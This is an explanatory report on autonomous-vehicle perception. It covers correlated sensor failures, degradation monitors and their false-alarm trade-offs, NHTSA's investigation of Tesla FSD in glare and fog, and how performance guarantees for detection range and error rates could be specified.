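If two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, a correlation of 0.1 between their misses, which many statisticians would call weak, makes joint misses about a hundred times more frequent than if the misses were independent. This correlation can arise without any physical connection between the sensors, because a shared condition such as fog can make both miss, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If fog is present for 1% of the driving time, and each sensor misses 10% of pedestrians in fog and none otherwise, each has an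 overall miss rate of 0.001. Even if the misses within the fog are independent, both sensors miss 1% of the pedestrians there, which is one in 10,000 overall.

Fog impairs both cameras and lidar but largely spares radar. Spray, slush and ice can cover all three. Darkness and low sun mainly affect cameras, so lidar and radar add most in those conditions, although a pedestrian in dark clothes at night gives the camera little contrast and reflects little laser light. Faults inside the vehicle can also affect several sensors at once, such as a failure in a shared power supply, a wrong clock or an error in the correction for the car's own motion. If the detection software for the camera and lidar was trained on data from the same drives, both detectors may fail to recognise a person lying on the road.

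A single correlation for all driving is therefore of limited use. In the fog example, a company could eliminate every joint miss by keeping its vehicles out of fog, without improving either sensor.

### Does redundancy make testing easier?

Redundancy appeals to testers because it seems to reduce the evidence they need. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses at most one pedestrian in a million, a company needs about 3 million independent test cases without a miss (−ln 0.05 / p, where p is the maximum miss rate). If it could assume that two sensors fail independently, it would only have to show that each misses at most one in 1,000, which takes about 3,700 cases per sensor.

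*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses German traffic statistics to estimate how many labelled images it would take to prove that AI perception causes fewer fatal accidents than human drivers do. Under the paper's most favourable assumptions, proving this directly would take 1.5 trillion images, which would cost more than €1 trillion to label. Two independent subsystems would reduce the number to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between their errors would raise it to 37 billion.

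A company can't assume that the correlation is low, and measuring it takes about as much testing as the company would otherwise save. In the one-in-a-million example, the correlation would have to be about 0.001 or less, and showing that again takes roughly 3 million cases. Redundancy can therefore make a system safer without greatly reducing the testing needed to prove statistically that it is safe. The calculation also applies only when each subsystem can trigger a response by itself. An early-fusion network counts as one system, so engineers have to test it as a whole.

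Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly image classifiers' errors were correlated in small experiments. Two networks trained on the same data to read handwritten letters had an error correlation of 0.71. Using separate training data reduced it to 0.58, while using a different architecture made almost no difference. When five networks each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle, to imitate different sensors in a simplified way, the average correlation was about 0.25. The networks' most confident errors coincided almost completely, though mislabelled images may explain part of this, since both networks count as wrong when the label is wrong.

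These figures can't be applied to vehicles, because cameras, lidar and radar differ from each other far more than two views of a digit do, and because the toy networks were wrong in roughly 10% to 30% of cases, not 0.1%. But they show that using separate networks, or even separate inputs, doesn't guarantee independent errors.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

Unlike its competitors, Tesla relies on cameras. It removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and it has never sold a car with lidar, according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night*. Musk's best-known argument is that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. Teslarati reports his claim that Tesla's cars use "direct photon counting" to see into bright sunlight and in the dark. This presumably means that the network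 receives raw sensor values before any image processing. Raw values preserve detail that a processed picture loses, but not in pixels that the sun has saturated.

Musk also argued in 2025 that lidar and radar can reduce safety because their data conflict with the cameras' data, DonanımHaber reports. Such conflicts are a real engineering problem. If any one sensor can trigger emergency braking, the false alarms of all sensors add up, and a car that brakes hard for nothing may get hit from behind. If two sensors must agree before the car brakes, a miss by either can cause a collision. The snow and equal-weight results also show that bad fusion can waste a good sensor's data or perform worse than that sensor alone. But Grace-BEV and VG-SAF reduced these losses without removing a sensor. Removing one also doesn't remove the error behind a conflict. If the camera misses a cyclist and no other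 sensor detects the cyclist, the software has no sign of the error.

Cameras are cheap enough to put in every car that Tesla sells. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Musk hopes to turn hundreds of thousands of customers' cars into taxis through a software update, although federal regulators are investigating the software. A fleet of that size could also record far more rare situations for training than Waymo's roughly 4,000 vehicles. More recordings help with situations that are rare but visible, but they help much less when the camera hasn't captured the information.

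The cats that limit Tesla's night service in Austin are such a case. On 3 October 2026, Musk described the task: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark." Potter explains in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that such an animal gives a camera almost no contrast. The matching colours affect a lidar less, but a kitten is a difficult target for it too. At 30 metres, laser measurements 0.1° apart are 5 centimetres apart on the target, so a kitten 20 centimetres long returns about four points in each scan line that hits it.

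Waymo's vehicles operate around the clock. This is consistent with the argument for lidar and radar, but it doesn't show that those sensors are the reason, because the two companies also differ in software and experience. More sensors also don't prevent every accident. According to DonanımHaber, a Waymo vehicle has run over a cat.

Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo accepts part of Musk's reasoning. In a talk covered by TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, he said human drivers prove that driving by sight is possible. But he argued that cameras alone would only "approximately match" human performance, and he considers the other sensors more than a backup. Waymo and Tesla therefore disagree partly about how safe a robotaxi must be. The comparison with human eyes gives some support to using cameras alone if a robotaxi only has to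 drive as well as a person, but a much safer one needs to detect things that people miss, such as a pedestrian in the dark beyond the headlights.

### How Waymo validates driving in bad weather

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company prepares for snow, in four steps:

1. It collects data on different winter conditions, from light dustings to whiteouts. Its cars have covered tens of thousands of miles in places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada.
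2. It adapts one common system for all cities. Heating elements and automatic cleaning keep the sensors clear, and the software distinguishes snow, slush and ice and slows the car when grip is low.
3. It tests the system on public roads, on closed courses (for example, losing traction on ice) and in simulation, which covers rare events such as the heavy snow in New Orleans in early 2025.
4. It opens the service with rules on when vehicles may operate in local conditions.

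This method addresses several weaknesses of corruption benchmarks, since it uses real snow, tests the complete vehicle and limits where and when the vehicle drives. However, Waymo's description contains no miss rates, pass marks or comparisons between simulated and real snow, so outsiders can't judge the result. The mileage is also small for estimating how often rare failures happen. If the cars had driven 50,000 miles in snow without a serious failure, that would show with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less often than about once every 17,000 miles.

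### A legal requirement for three kinds of sensor

A bill before the New Jersey Legislature, S1677, would create a three-year pilot programme for fully driverless vehicles. Nowell's *A New Jersey Robotaxi Bill (S1677) Demands 3 Sensor Types* quotes its requirement for "a camera system and two distinct sensing modalities" that can detect and track obstacles if the cameras fail. The clause doesn't name Tesla, but the company's current cars would not qualify. A Senate committee approved a revised version in May 2026, and by autumn the bill was still waiting in the budget committee. The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla’s Robotaxi with one line about sensors* was therefore premature in July when it described the state as about to write the rule into law.

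Tesla is asking its customers to oppose the bill, arguing on its campaign page, *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677*, that the bill would deny residents cheaper travel and greater independence. Asianet Newsable quotes a more fundamental objection, that the bill bans a technology instead of judging safety by outcomes and performance.

The objection has some force, because a vehicle could carry all three kinds of sensor and still run a detector that fails when the lidar drops out. The clause also addresses only camera failure, which BEVFusion handled fairly well in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. However, an inspector can check in minutes whether a car has a lidar, whereas a rule based on performance would need evidence about very rare failures, which takes many test cases to gather.

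## Can a vehicle tell when its sensors no longer see well enough?

Only equipment on board can check whether something such as ice is covering a car's lidar during a drive. Engineers call this degradation detection. A runtime monitor, a program that runs alongside the perception system while the car drives, estimates whether sensing is still good enough to rely on. If it isn't, the vehicle can slow down, stop or alert a driver. A useful monitor has to raise the alarm early enough for one of these responses to work, but not so often that the car becomes unusable.

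### What a monitor can measure

The simplest monitors are self-tests, which check whether the sensor itself is working. Its electronics compare temperature, supply voltage or laser power with fixed limits, and the receiving computer checks that each frame arrives complete and on time. A frozen camera is easy to catch because random noise makes two consecutive real images differ slightly, so an exact repeat means the picture has stopped updating. Self-tests work well for broken parts and lost data, but they don't detect fog because a camera in fog is still working correctly.

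Software can instead measure the quality of the sensor data. For a camera, it can calculate the share of saturated pixels (a sign of glare), the spread of brightness values (low in fog) or the strength of fine edges (low when the lens is out of focus). Dirt on the lens shows up as a patch that stays the same while the rest of the scene moves. For a lidar, useful signs are fewer distant points and a cluster of faint points close to the car, where fog reflects the laser.

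Some quality measures can be converted into physical units. Fog reduces the contrast of an object at distance d by the factor exp(−βd), so two identical road markings at distances d₁ and d₂, with measured contrasts C₁ and C₂, give

β = ln(C₁/C₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

If the contrast is 30% at 20 metres and 9% at 40 metres, β is about 0.06 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of 50 metres. The estimate is wrong if the farther marking is more worn. Most quality measures have a similar weakness, because an ordinary scene can resemble a degraded one. For example, a blank wall has few edges, and an open field returns few lidar points.

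A car with several sensors can also compare their results. If the camera repeatedly detects vehicles at 60 metres where the lidar has no points, at least one sensor has a problem. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which is wrong, though a third sensor may help identify it. The comparison produces no warning when fog makes both sensors miss the same car. Tesla's camera-only cars can compare only overlapping camera views and successive frames. Successive frames can reveal some errors, since a real lorry doesn't vanish for half a second or jump five metres sideways.

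Another approach looks for input unlike the training data. A neural network turns each image into a list of internal values, z. Engineers record the mean μ and the covariance Σ (how much the values vary, and how they vary together) for familiar images, and then calculate for each new image

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

For a single value, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit that, for example, 99% of familiar images stay below. But D measures how unfamiliar an image is, which doesn't always predict whether the detector will fail. A strangely painted bus in clear air may trigger the alarm although the detector finds it easily. Dense fog may hide a pedestrian without triggering the alarm if the training data contained fog.

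Error predictors estimate more directly whether the perception output is wrong. Engineers run the detector on labelled images, record where it misses objects, and train a second model to predict those misses from the conditions. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes earlier versions that learned from artificially degraded images, such as blurred ones. The second model is often another neural network, so engineers can't easily explain its failures, and it may fail on the same unusual scenes as the detector.

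A detector's confidence score cannot replace a monitor. Salvi and colleagues point out that changing conditions can cause a detector to assign high scores to wrong detections and low scores to correct ones. A missed pedestrian may also have no score at all, because the detector scores only the boxes it outputs.

### Missed degradation and needless stops

Every monitor that produces a score needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more real degradation but also causes more false alarms. Because most driving takes place in good conditions, even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

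In an invented example, a vehicle drives for 1,000 hours, or 60,000 minutes, and its sensing is too poor for 1% of that time, or 600 minutes. The other 59,400 minutes are good. The monitor makes one decision per minute.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of degraded minutes detected | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate in good minutes | 2% | 0.1% |
| Degraded minutes missed | 30 | 120 |
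| False alarms | 1,188 | 59 |
| Share of all alarms that are false | 68% | 11% |

At the sensitive setting, a car that stopped at every alarm would stop needlessly more than once an hour. The strict setting reduces this to about once every 17 hours, but the car then drives for four times as many minutes with degraded sensing and no warning.

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that sensing is degraded, M the cost of driving on when it is, and N the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice when

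p · M > (1 − p) · N, or p > N / (N + M)

If driving on is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop as soon as p exceeds about 2%. If slowing down is only a tenth as bad as stopping and prevents the same harm, it becomes worthwhile at about 0.2%. This is a reason for the car to slow on weak evidence and stop only on stronger evidence. The harm also depends on where the car is. A needless stop annoys the passengers on a quiet street but can cause a crash in the fast lane of a motorway.

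Engineers often reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious frames in a row. This helps much less than it would if false alarms were independent between frames, because the wall or low-contrast field that caused the first one is usually still there in the next frame. With an independent 2% chance per frame, five false alarms in a row would almost never happen. Requiring several frames also delays the alarm. At ten frames per second, five frames take half a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres.

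### A monitor with readable rules

Salvi and colleagues tried to build an error predictor whose reasoning an engineer can check. They ran a standard object detector, YOLOv5, on photographs from BDD100K, a public driving dataset, and recorded whether it missed any objects. Each photograph came with eight descriptors. Three were labels for weather, scene type and time of day, and the other five described brightness, contrast, clearness and blur.

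The program groups similar conditions into "data clouds", each with a typical example p. How strongly a new set of conditions o belongs to a cloud is

μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

where σ is the spread of the cloud. The value is 1 for conditions identical to the example and falls towards 0 as they become less similar. These are fuzzy rules, because an image can belong to a cloud to a degree. Each cloud has a rule of the form "if conditions resemble this example, then the detector is reliable" (or unreliable).

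Training produced ten clouds. The two unreliable ones covered very dark city streets on clear nights and overcast city streets in daytime. An engineer might not have thought to exclude overcast daytime streets, which are an ordinary condition, and snowy city streets by day counted as reliable. The researchers removed the two unreliable clouds from the detector's operational design domain (ODD), which left 87% of the 2,626 validation images within it. The paper also uses the clouds to calculate a crash rate for a safety case.

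They then compared how well the fuzzy monitor, three other trained monitors and one that raised alarms at random caught hazardous misses, meaning stopped cars in the critical area ahead that the detector overlooked. All three rates are shares of all images tested. Safety gain covers images with a hazardous miss that the monitor caught, remaining hazard covers those with a hazardous miss that it didn't catch, and availability cost covers those that it flagged although there was no hazardous miss. The counts in the last column follow from the published rates and the number of images.

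| Monitor | Safety gain | Remaining hazard | Availability cost | Hazardous misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% | 4 of 10 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39.1% | 5 of 13 |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 39.6% | 3 of 13 |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% | 11 of 13 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.00% | 0.50% | 3.2% | 0 of 13 |

The fuzzy monitor interfered least with driving, but it caught none of the hazardous misses. The neural network caught most of them, but it did so by rejecting more than three-quarters of all images, which would make a car nearly useless. Salvi and colleagues write in their abstract that their monitor increased safety more than the alternatives while maintaining availability, but their figures support only the claim about availability.

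They attribute the low safety gain to the restricted operational design domain, which leaves few errors to catch. This explains why the gain would be small, since it could have been only about 0.5% even with a perfect monitor, but it doesn't explain why the gain was zero.

None of the monitors clearly beat random flagging in this test, although 13 hazardous misses are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Flagging 77% of images at random would catch about 10 of the 13, and the neural network caught 11. Naive Bayes caught 38% of the hazardous misses while flagging 39% of the other images, and the decision tree did worse than chance. These comparisons are approximate because the implied totals differ between monitors without explanation.

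Around 40% of the images had missed objects of any kind, and the fuzzy monitor flagged about 4% of those images, reducing availability by 1.4%. The weather and scene labels came with the dataset, but in a real car another part of the system would have to determine them from the same degraded images.

### How much time is there?

Even a correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. The distance that a car covers between the start of degradation and standstill is

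d = v · (t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t₁ the time until the monitor recognises the problem, t₂ the time until an alert or fallback starts, t₃ the time until the brakes respond, and a the deceleration. The following example uses assumed times for a supervised car at 100 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s².

| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Degradation begins, and the monitor recognises it | 1.0 s | 28 m |
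| The system decides and alerts the driver | 0.5 s | 14 m |
| The driver looks up, understands and brakes | 2.5 s | 69 m |
| The car brakes to a standstill | 4.6 s | 64 m |
| Total | 8.6 s | 175 m |

If the car brakes by itself as soon as the fallback starts, it travels about 106 metres in total before stopping from 100 km/h. If fog reduces the distance at which the cameras can detect a stopped car to 60 metres, neither the automatic car nor the supervised one can stop in time from that speed. The supervised car would have to be travelling at 43 km/h or less, and the automatic one at about 69 km/h or less. A monitor therefore protects a car best when it slows the car before an obstacle comes into range.

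The amount of warning a car can get depends on the condition. Fog often thickens over hundreds of metres, so the car can slow down gradually. Glare can begin within a single frame as the car leaves a tunnel, and a dust cloud can be almost as sudden. The car can get earlier warning of glare by predicting it, because the sun's position and the road's direction are known in advance.

The time available can be much shorter than in the table. In the scenario Salvi and colleagues used, the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. At the ten frames per second they assume, this takes 1.4 seconds. A monitor that needs one second to recognise the problem leaves 0.4 seconds for everything else.

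Stopping also has risks. The car has to find a safe place to stop using the same sensors that have just deteriorated, and if it stops in its lane in fog, other drivers may see it too late.

### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

The most detailed public case about degradation detection concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has been investigating whether FSD recognises poor visibility and warns the driver in time, but it has not concluded that the cars have a defect.

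NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury.

Three weeks later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) asked Tesla for details of every visibility warning and for the time between the last warning and each crash. The agency suspected that drivers didn't realise they were responsible for choosing suitable conditions for the system. The driver therefore has to enforce the ODD, which is hard because a person can see fog but can't tell how far the cameras can still detect a car through it. In glare, a driver using a sun visor may see the road well while the camera image is partly white.

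On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more thorough stage of the investigation. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), raises the number of vehicles to an estimated 3,203,754 and the number of crashes to nine, with one death and one injury. It also names six more recent incidents for analysis. In 2024, NHTSA described the problem as a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility, but by 2026 it was describing a degradation detection system that failed to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

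According to NHTSA, in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's system didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If these findings hold, the detector missed the obstacle in the same crashes in which the monitor gave no useful warning that the detector had become unreliable.

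NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the monitor's history in its summary of the preliminary evaluation. Tesla introduced the monitor through a software update when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and started developing an improved version of the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the improved version "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had carried it, which could mean only that an alert would have come earlier. The analysis implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six.

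The monitor's failure rate can't be calculated from nine crashes alone, because that requires knowing how many times it operated in poor visibility, including the times when it worked and nothing happened. NHTSA also believes such crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

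On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for much of the evidence that an outsider would need to judge a monitor:

- the greatest distances at which FSD can detect an object and classify it, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures relative speed in each
- the time from when an obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it, and from then until it decides whether to stay engaged
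- the time from first detection to any alert, and from the alert to disengagement
- any braking, slowing or steering at or before disengagement
- the reduced-visibility conditions that the system can't recognise at all
- for two versions of the monitor, the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct silences, and how many training and test examples showed fog, glare or dust

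The distances and times should be considered together, because an alert two seconds after the car enters fog may be early enough if the cameras can still detect a stopped car at 150 metres, but not if they can detect one only at 40 metres. For conditions that vary in strength, NHTSA also wants physical values such as visibility range, which corruption benchmarks often lack.

Several of NHTSA's requests concern the balance between missed degradation and false alarms. NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed degradation. It also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. An alert without a chime may annoy drivers less if many alarms are false, but a driver who is looking away is less likely to notice it.

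Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of cameras' limits. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches what cameras miss. The title supports this reading, but the contents are not public.

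### Tesla's account

Much of Tesla's side of the case is confidential. In December 2024, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its answers secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use them to improve their technology (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2024). Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's investigation page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

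Tesla's main public technical answer to sun glare, fog and dust is direct photon counting. When an analyst asked about these conditions in April 2025, Elon Musk replied that glare does not blind the cameras, according to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He said that the usual image processor washes out the picture and adds noise, so Tesla bypasses it and uses the sensor's raw counts. He said that a car can then "drive pretty much straight at the sun", and that in fog the system probably sees slightly better than the average person.

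Raw counts can help with some glare, though not where the sun has saturated the pixels. In fog, they may preserve faint differences in brightness, but the droplets scatter much of the light from a distant car before it reaches the lens. Musk gave no detection distances or error rates. At the time of the March upgrade, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had deployed photon counting or which cars had it. In its July request, NHTSA asked whether photon counting would have helped in each crash.

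Tesla's owner's manual is more cautious than Musk. Under *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, it warns that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog "can significantly degrade performance", and that FSD needs a fully attentive driver ready to act at any moment.

That warning supports Tesla's position that the driver is the safeguard. A driver who is watching the road can brake for a stopped car in fog whether or not an alert sounds, so a late alert doesn't by itself cause a crash. The argument is weaker if drivers have good reason to believe the system can cope. In its July letter, NHTSA quotes Tesla's statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks the company whether these statements are accurate. People also tend to pay less attention when automation usually works, as Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls,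 still hitting police cars* (2026) notes.

Digital Trends still described the investigation as active after another Tesla crash on 13 October 2026. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was engaged in that crash. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* (2026) says an engineering analysis typically takes up to 18 months, after which NHTSA either closes the case or pushes for a recall. On that schedule, NHTSA would decide by about September 2027.

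## What would a performance guarantee for perception have to promise?

Elon Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions" is not a performance guarantee, because it doesn't specify what the cameras will detect, at what distance or how reliably. A usable guarantee must specify the quantity it limits, the conditions, the permitted error rate, the confidence, and what the vehicle does when the conditions no longer hold. The earlier invented example (with 95% confidence, at most one pedestrian in 10,000 missed within 50 metres when visibility is above 100 metres) includes all of these except what the vehicle does when the conditions no longer hold.

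A performance guarantee for perception can allow dangerous errors if it limits the wrong quantity. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, 2017) describes a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car has to start braking at about 3 m/s² if the vehicle is in its lane, but can drive on if the vehicle is 5 metres to the side. Confusing the two positions is an error of 3.3% of the distance, so a guarantee that limits position errors to 5% of the distance would permit it. The paper therefore measures sideways position relative to the lane.

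The guarantee must also specify the unit of its error rate. At ten frames per second, a detector that misses an object in 1% of frames has 360 missed frames per hour. These could be 360 isolated gaps or one pedestrian who goes undetected for 36 seconds, which is much more dangerous.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes specifying the conditions by attaching a list of degraded states to every performance requirement. In its example, a detector has to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in the correct position, when the vehicle is 50 metres away, under all the conditions in a numbered row of a table. The table for camera faults that arise in use, such as scratches, obstructions or a displaced sensor, has 108 rows. Four more tables cover manufacturing, ageing, environment and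 interactions with the rest of the car, and combining all five would give about 80 million situations.

Their example still lacks an error rate and a confidence level. Some of the states are also defined circularly. A "low" level of lens scratches is one that the perception software can tolerate, so a guarantee that the software works with low scratches is true by definition. Defining the level by a measurement, such as the share of the lens that scratches cover, would avoid this.

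### Four forms of guarantee

| Form | Promise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | error(x) ≤ ε for every input x in a set C | The detector finds this pedestrian in every version of the image that is up to 20% darker |
| Probability bound | P(miss) ≤ δ over a stated mix of driving | The system misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 in a year of driving in this city |
| Bound conditional on visibility | P(miss within R(V), given measured visibility V) ≤ δ | When the car measures a visibility of 100 metres, the system misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 within 50 metres |
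| Perform or detect that you cannot | P(miss and no timely alarm) ≤ δ | The system misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 without warning |

A worst-case bound is the most demanding guarantee because a single counterexample, however rare, refutes it. It requires no assumption about how often a condition occurs, but engineers have to describe the set C of conditions exactly, as mathematical proofs also require. C can't include conditions that hide the pedestrian completely.

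A probability bound allows rare failures. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define one, called "probably approximately correct" sensing, that judges perception errors by their effect on driving. Let s be the true situation and Q(s, a) the value of taking action a in it. The planner picks the action with the highest value for the situation as sensed. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value of that action in s must be at most ε below that of the best action. Engineers can set several pairs of ε and δ, so that gross mistakes have to be much rarer than mild ones. The probabilities apply to a particular mix of driving, which the researchers would take from recordings of human drivers. If fog accounts for 1% of encounters with pedestrians, a limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters overall still permits up to one in 100 in fog.

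A bound conditional on visibility closes this loophole because it must hold at each level of fog separately. But it relies on the car's measurement of visibility, which can be wrong, and fog is often denser 50 metres ahead than around the car.

The fourth form also covers conditions in which perception is bound to fail. The probability of an unannounced miss is

P(miss and no alarm) = P(miss) × P(no alarm, given a miss)

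If the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor catches 90% of those misses in time, both miss one in 10,000. Engineers have to measure the monitor's catch rate on actual misses, because the monitor may fail in the same scenes as the detector. A monitor that sounded the alarm constantly would also satisfy this guarantee, so the guarantee also needs a limit on false alarms.

### From detection range to permitted speed

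The stopping distance is also the range at which a car has to detect a stationary obstacle. With all delays combined into one time t, it is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is again the speed and a the deceleration. With t = 0.5 seconds and a = 6 m/s², a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs 10 + 33 = 43 metres. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), it needs 15 + 75 = 90 metres.

Solving the formula for v gives the highest speed that a guaranteed range permits:

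v = a · (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

For a reliable range of 50 metres, this is 21.7 m/s, or 78 km/h. The next table adds a slippery road, on which the car brakes at only 3 m/s².

| Reliable detection range | Permitted speed, dry road | Permitted speed, slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 50 m | 78 km/h | 57 km/h |
| 100 m | 114 km/h | 83 km/h |

This turns a statement about perception into a rule that a planner can follow. If the guaranteed range falls from 100 to 50 metres as fog thickens, the car slows from 114 to 78 km/h and can still stop in time, with the same safety margin. A guarantee therefore has to provide the car with the current guaranteed range, so that the car can adapt its speed, but performance doesn't have to be equal in all weather.

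The result depends on the assumed times. Half a second is optimistic compared with the average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds that Vassilev and colleagues cite for automated test vehicles in California. With a reaction time of 0.9 seconds, a 50-metre range permits only 71 km/h on a dry road. The range must also be the distance at which the system has confirmed the obstacle, not the distance of its first, uncertain detection.

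The formula covers stationary obstacles in view. An oncoming car requires more range because both vehicles are closing the distance between them. A child who runs out from behind a parked van may come into view closer than the stopping distance, and no guarantee about detecting visible objects can prevent that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle hidden road users in the planner, which has to assume that someone may be there and moving at any reasonable speed.

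### Why runs of misses matter more than single frames

At ten frames per second, a single missed frame delays detection by a tenth of a second, or 3 metres of travel at 30 m/s, and a tracker usually fills in the missing detection. In the scenario Salvi and colleagues used, it took 14 consecutive misses to cause a crash with a stopped car.

Suppose that a detector misses a stopped car in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses 14 given frames in a row is 0.1¹⁴, which is practically zero. If instead each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the detector can still miss 10% of frames overall, but the chance that it misses those 14 frames rises to 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 2.5%.

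The second case is more realistic because the fog, dirt or unusual shape that caused the first miss is still there a tenth of a second later. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), which presents a safety framework for robots, also assumes that failed detections are correlated. It makes its probability guarantee more conservative to account for this, and reserves a separate share of the permitted risk for complete detection failures.

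A gap in detection can also lead to a collision after it ends. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) covers deliberate attacks, but losing sight of a car has the same effect whatever the cause. When the car ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the car had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and a vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 18 metres in that time.

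*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines a perception hazard as a sequence of errors in a particular driving scenario. One hazardous pattern is a drive in which the detector misses something within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames. For a car waiting to turn left, the pattern is any sequence of missed or misplaced detections that would make it turn in front of an oncoming vehicle. A guarantee in this form limits how often the pattern occurs, and a miss in a single frame may not count.

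### Phantom objects need a limit too

If a guarantee limits only misses, engineers can meet it by making the detector report an obstacle at the slightest doubt, but the car would then brake constantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also classify some false detections ("ghosts") as safety-critical, because they could cause a rear-end collision.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express both kinds of error in physical terms. They rearrange the braking formula to give the deceleration that an object seems to require:

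a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t))

where R is the distance to the object and Δv the speed at which the car is closing in on it. For a missed object, the score is the highest value of a while the miss lasts. For a phantom, it is the average a multiplied by the duration, which gives the speed that the car would lose.

In one recording, a tracker reported a non-existent object 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds while the car was driving at about 8 m/s. The braking demand never exceeded a gentle 1.6 m/s², but the total speed loss came to 7.2 m/s, almost the car's entire speed. In another recording, a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds, and the braking demand peaked at a moderate 2.4 m/s².

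Depending on the setting, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose for critical errors. The phantom scores are probably somewhat too high, because the average leaves out frames that required no braking while the duration includes them. The cars in the recordings also didn't react to the errors, so the scores are useful for finding serious mistakes in a large dataset but don't measure crash risk.

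### Which perception errors cause collisions?

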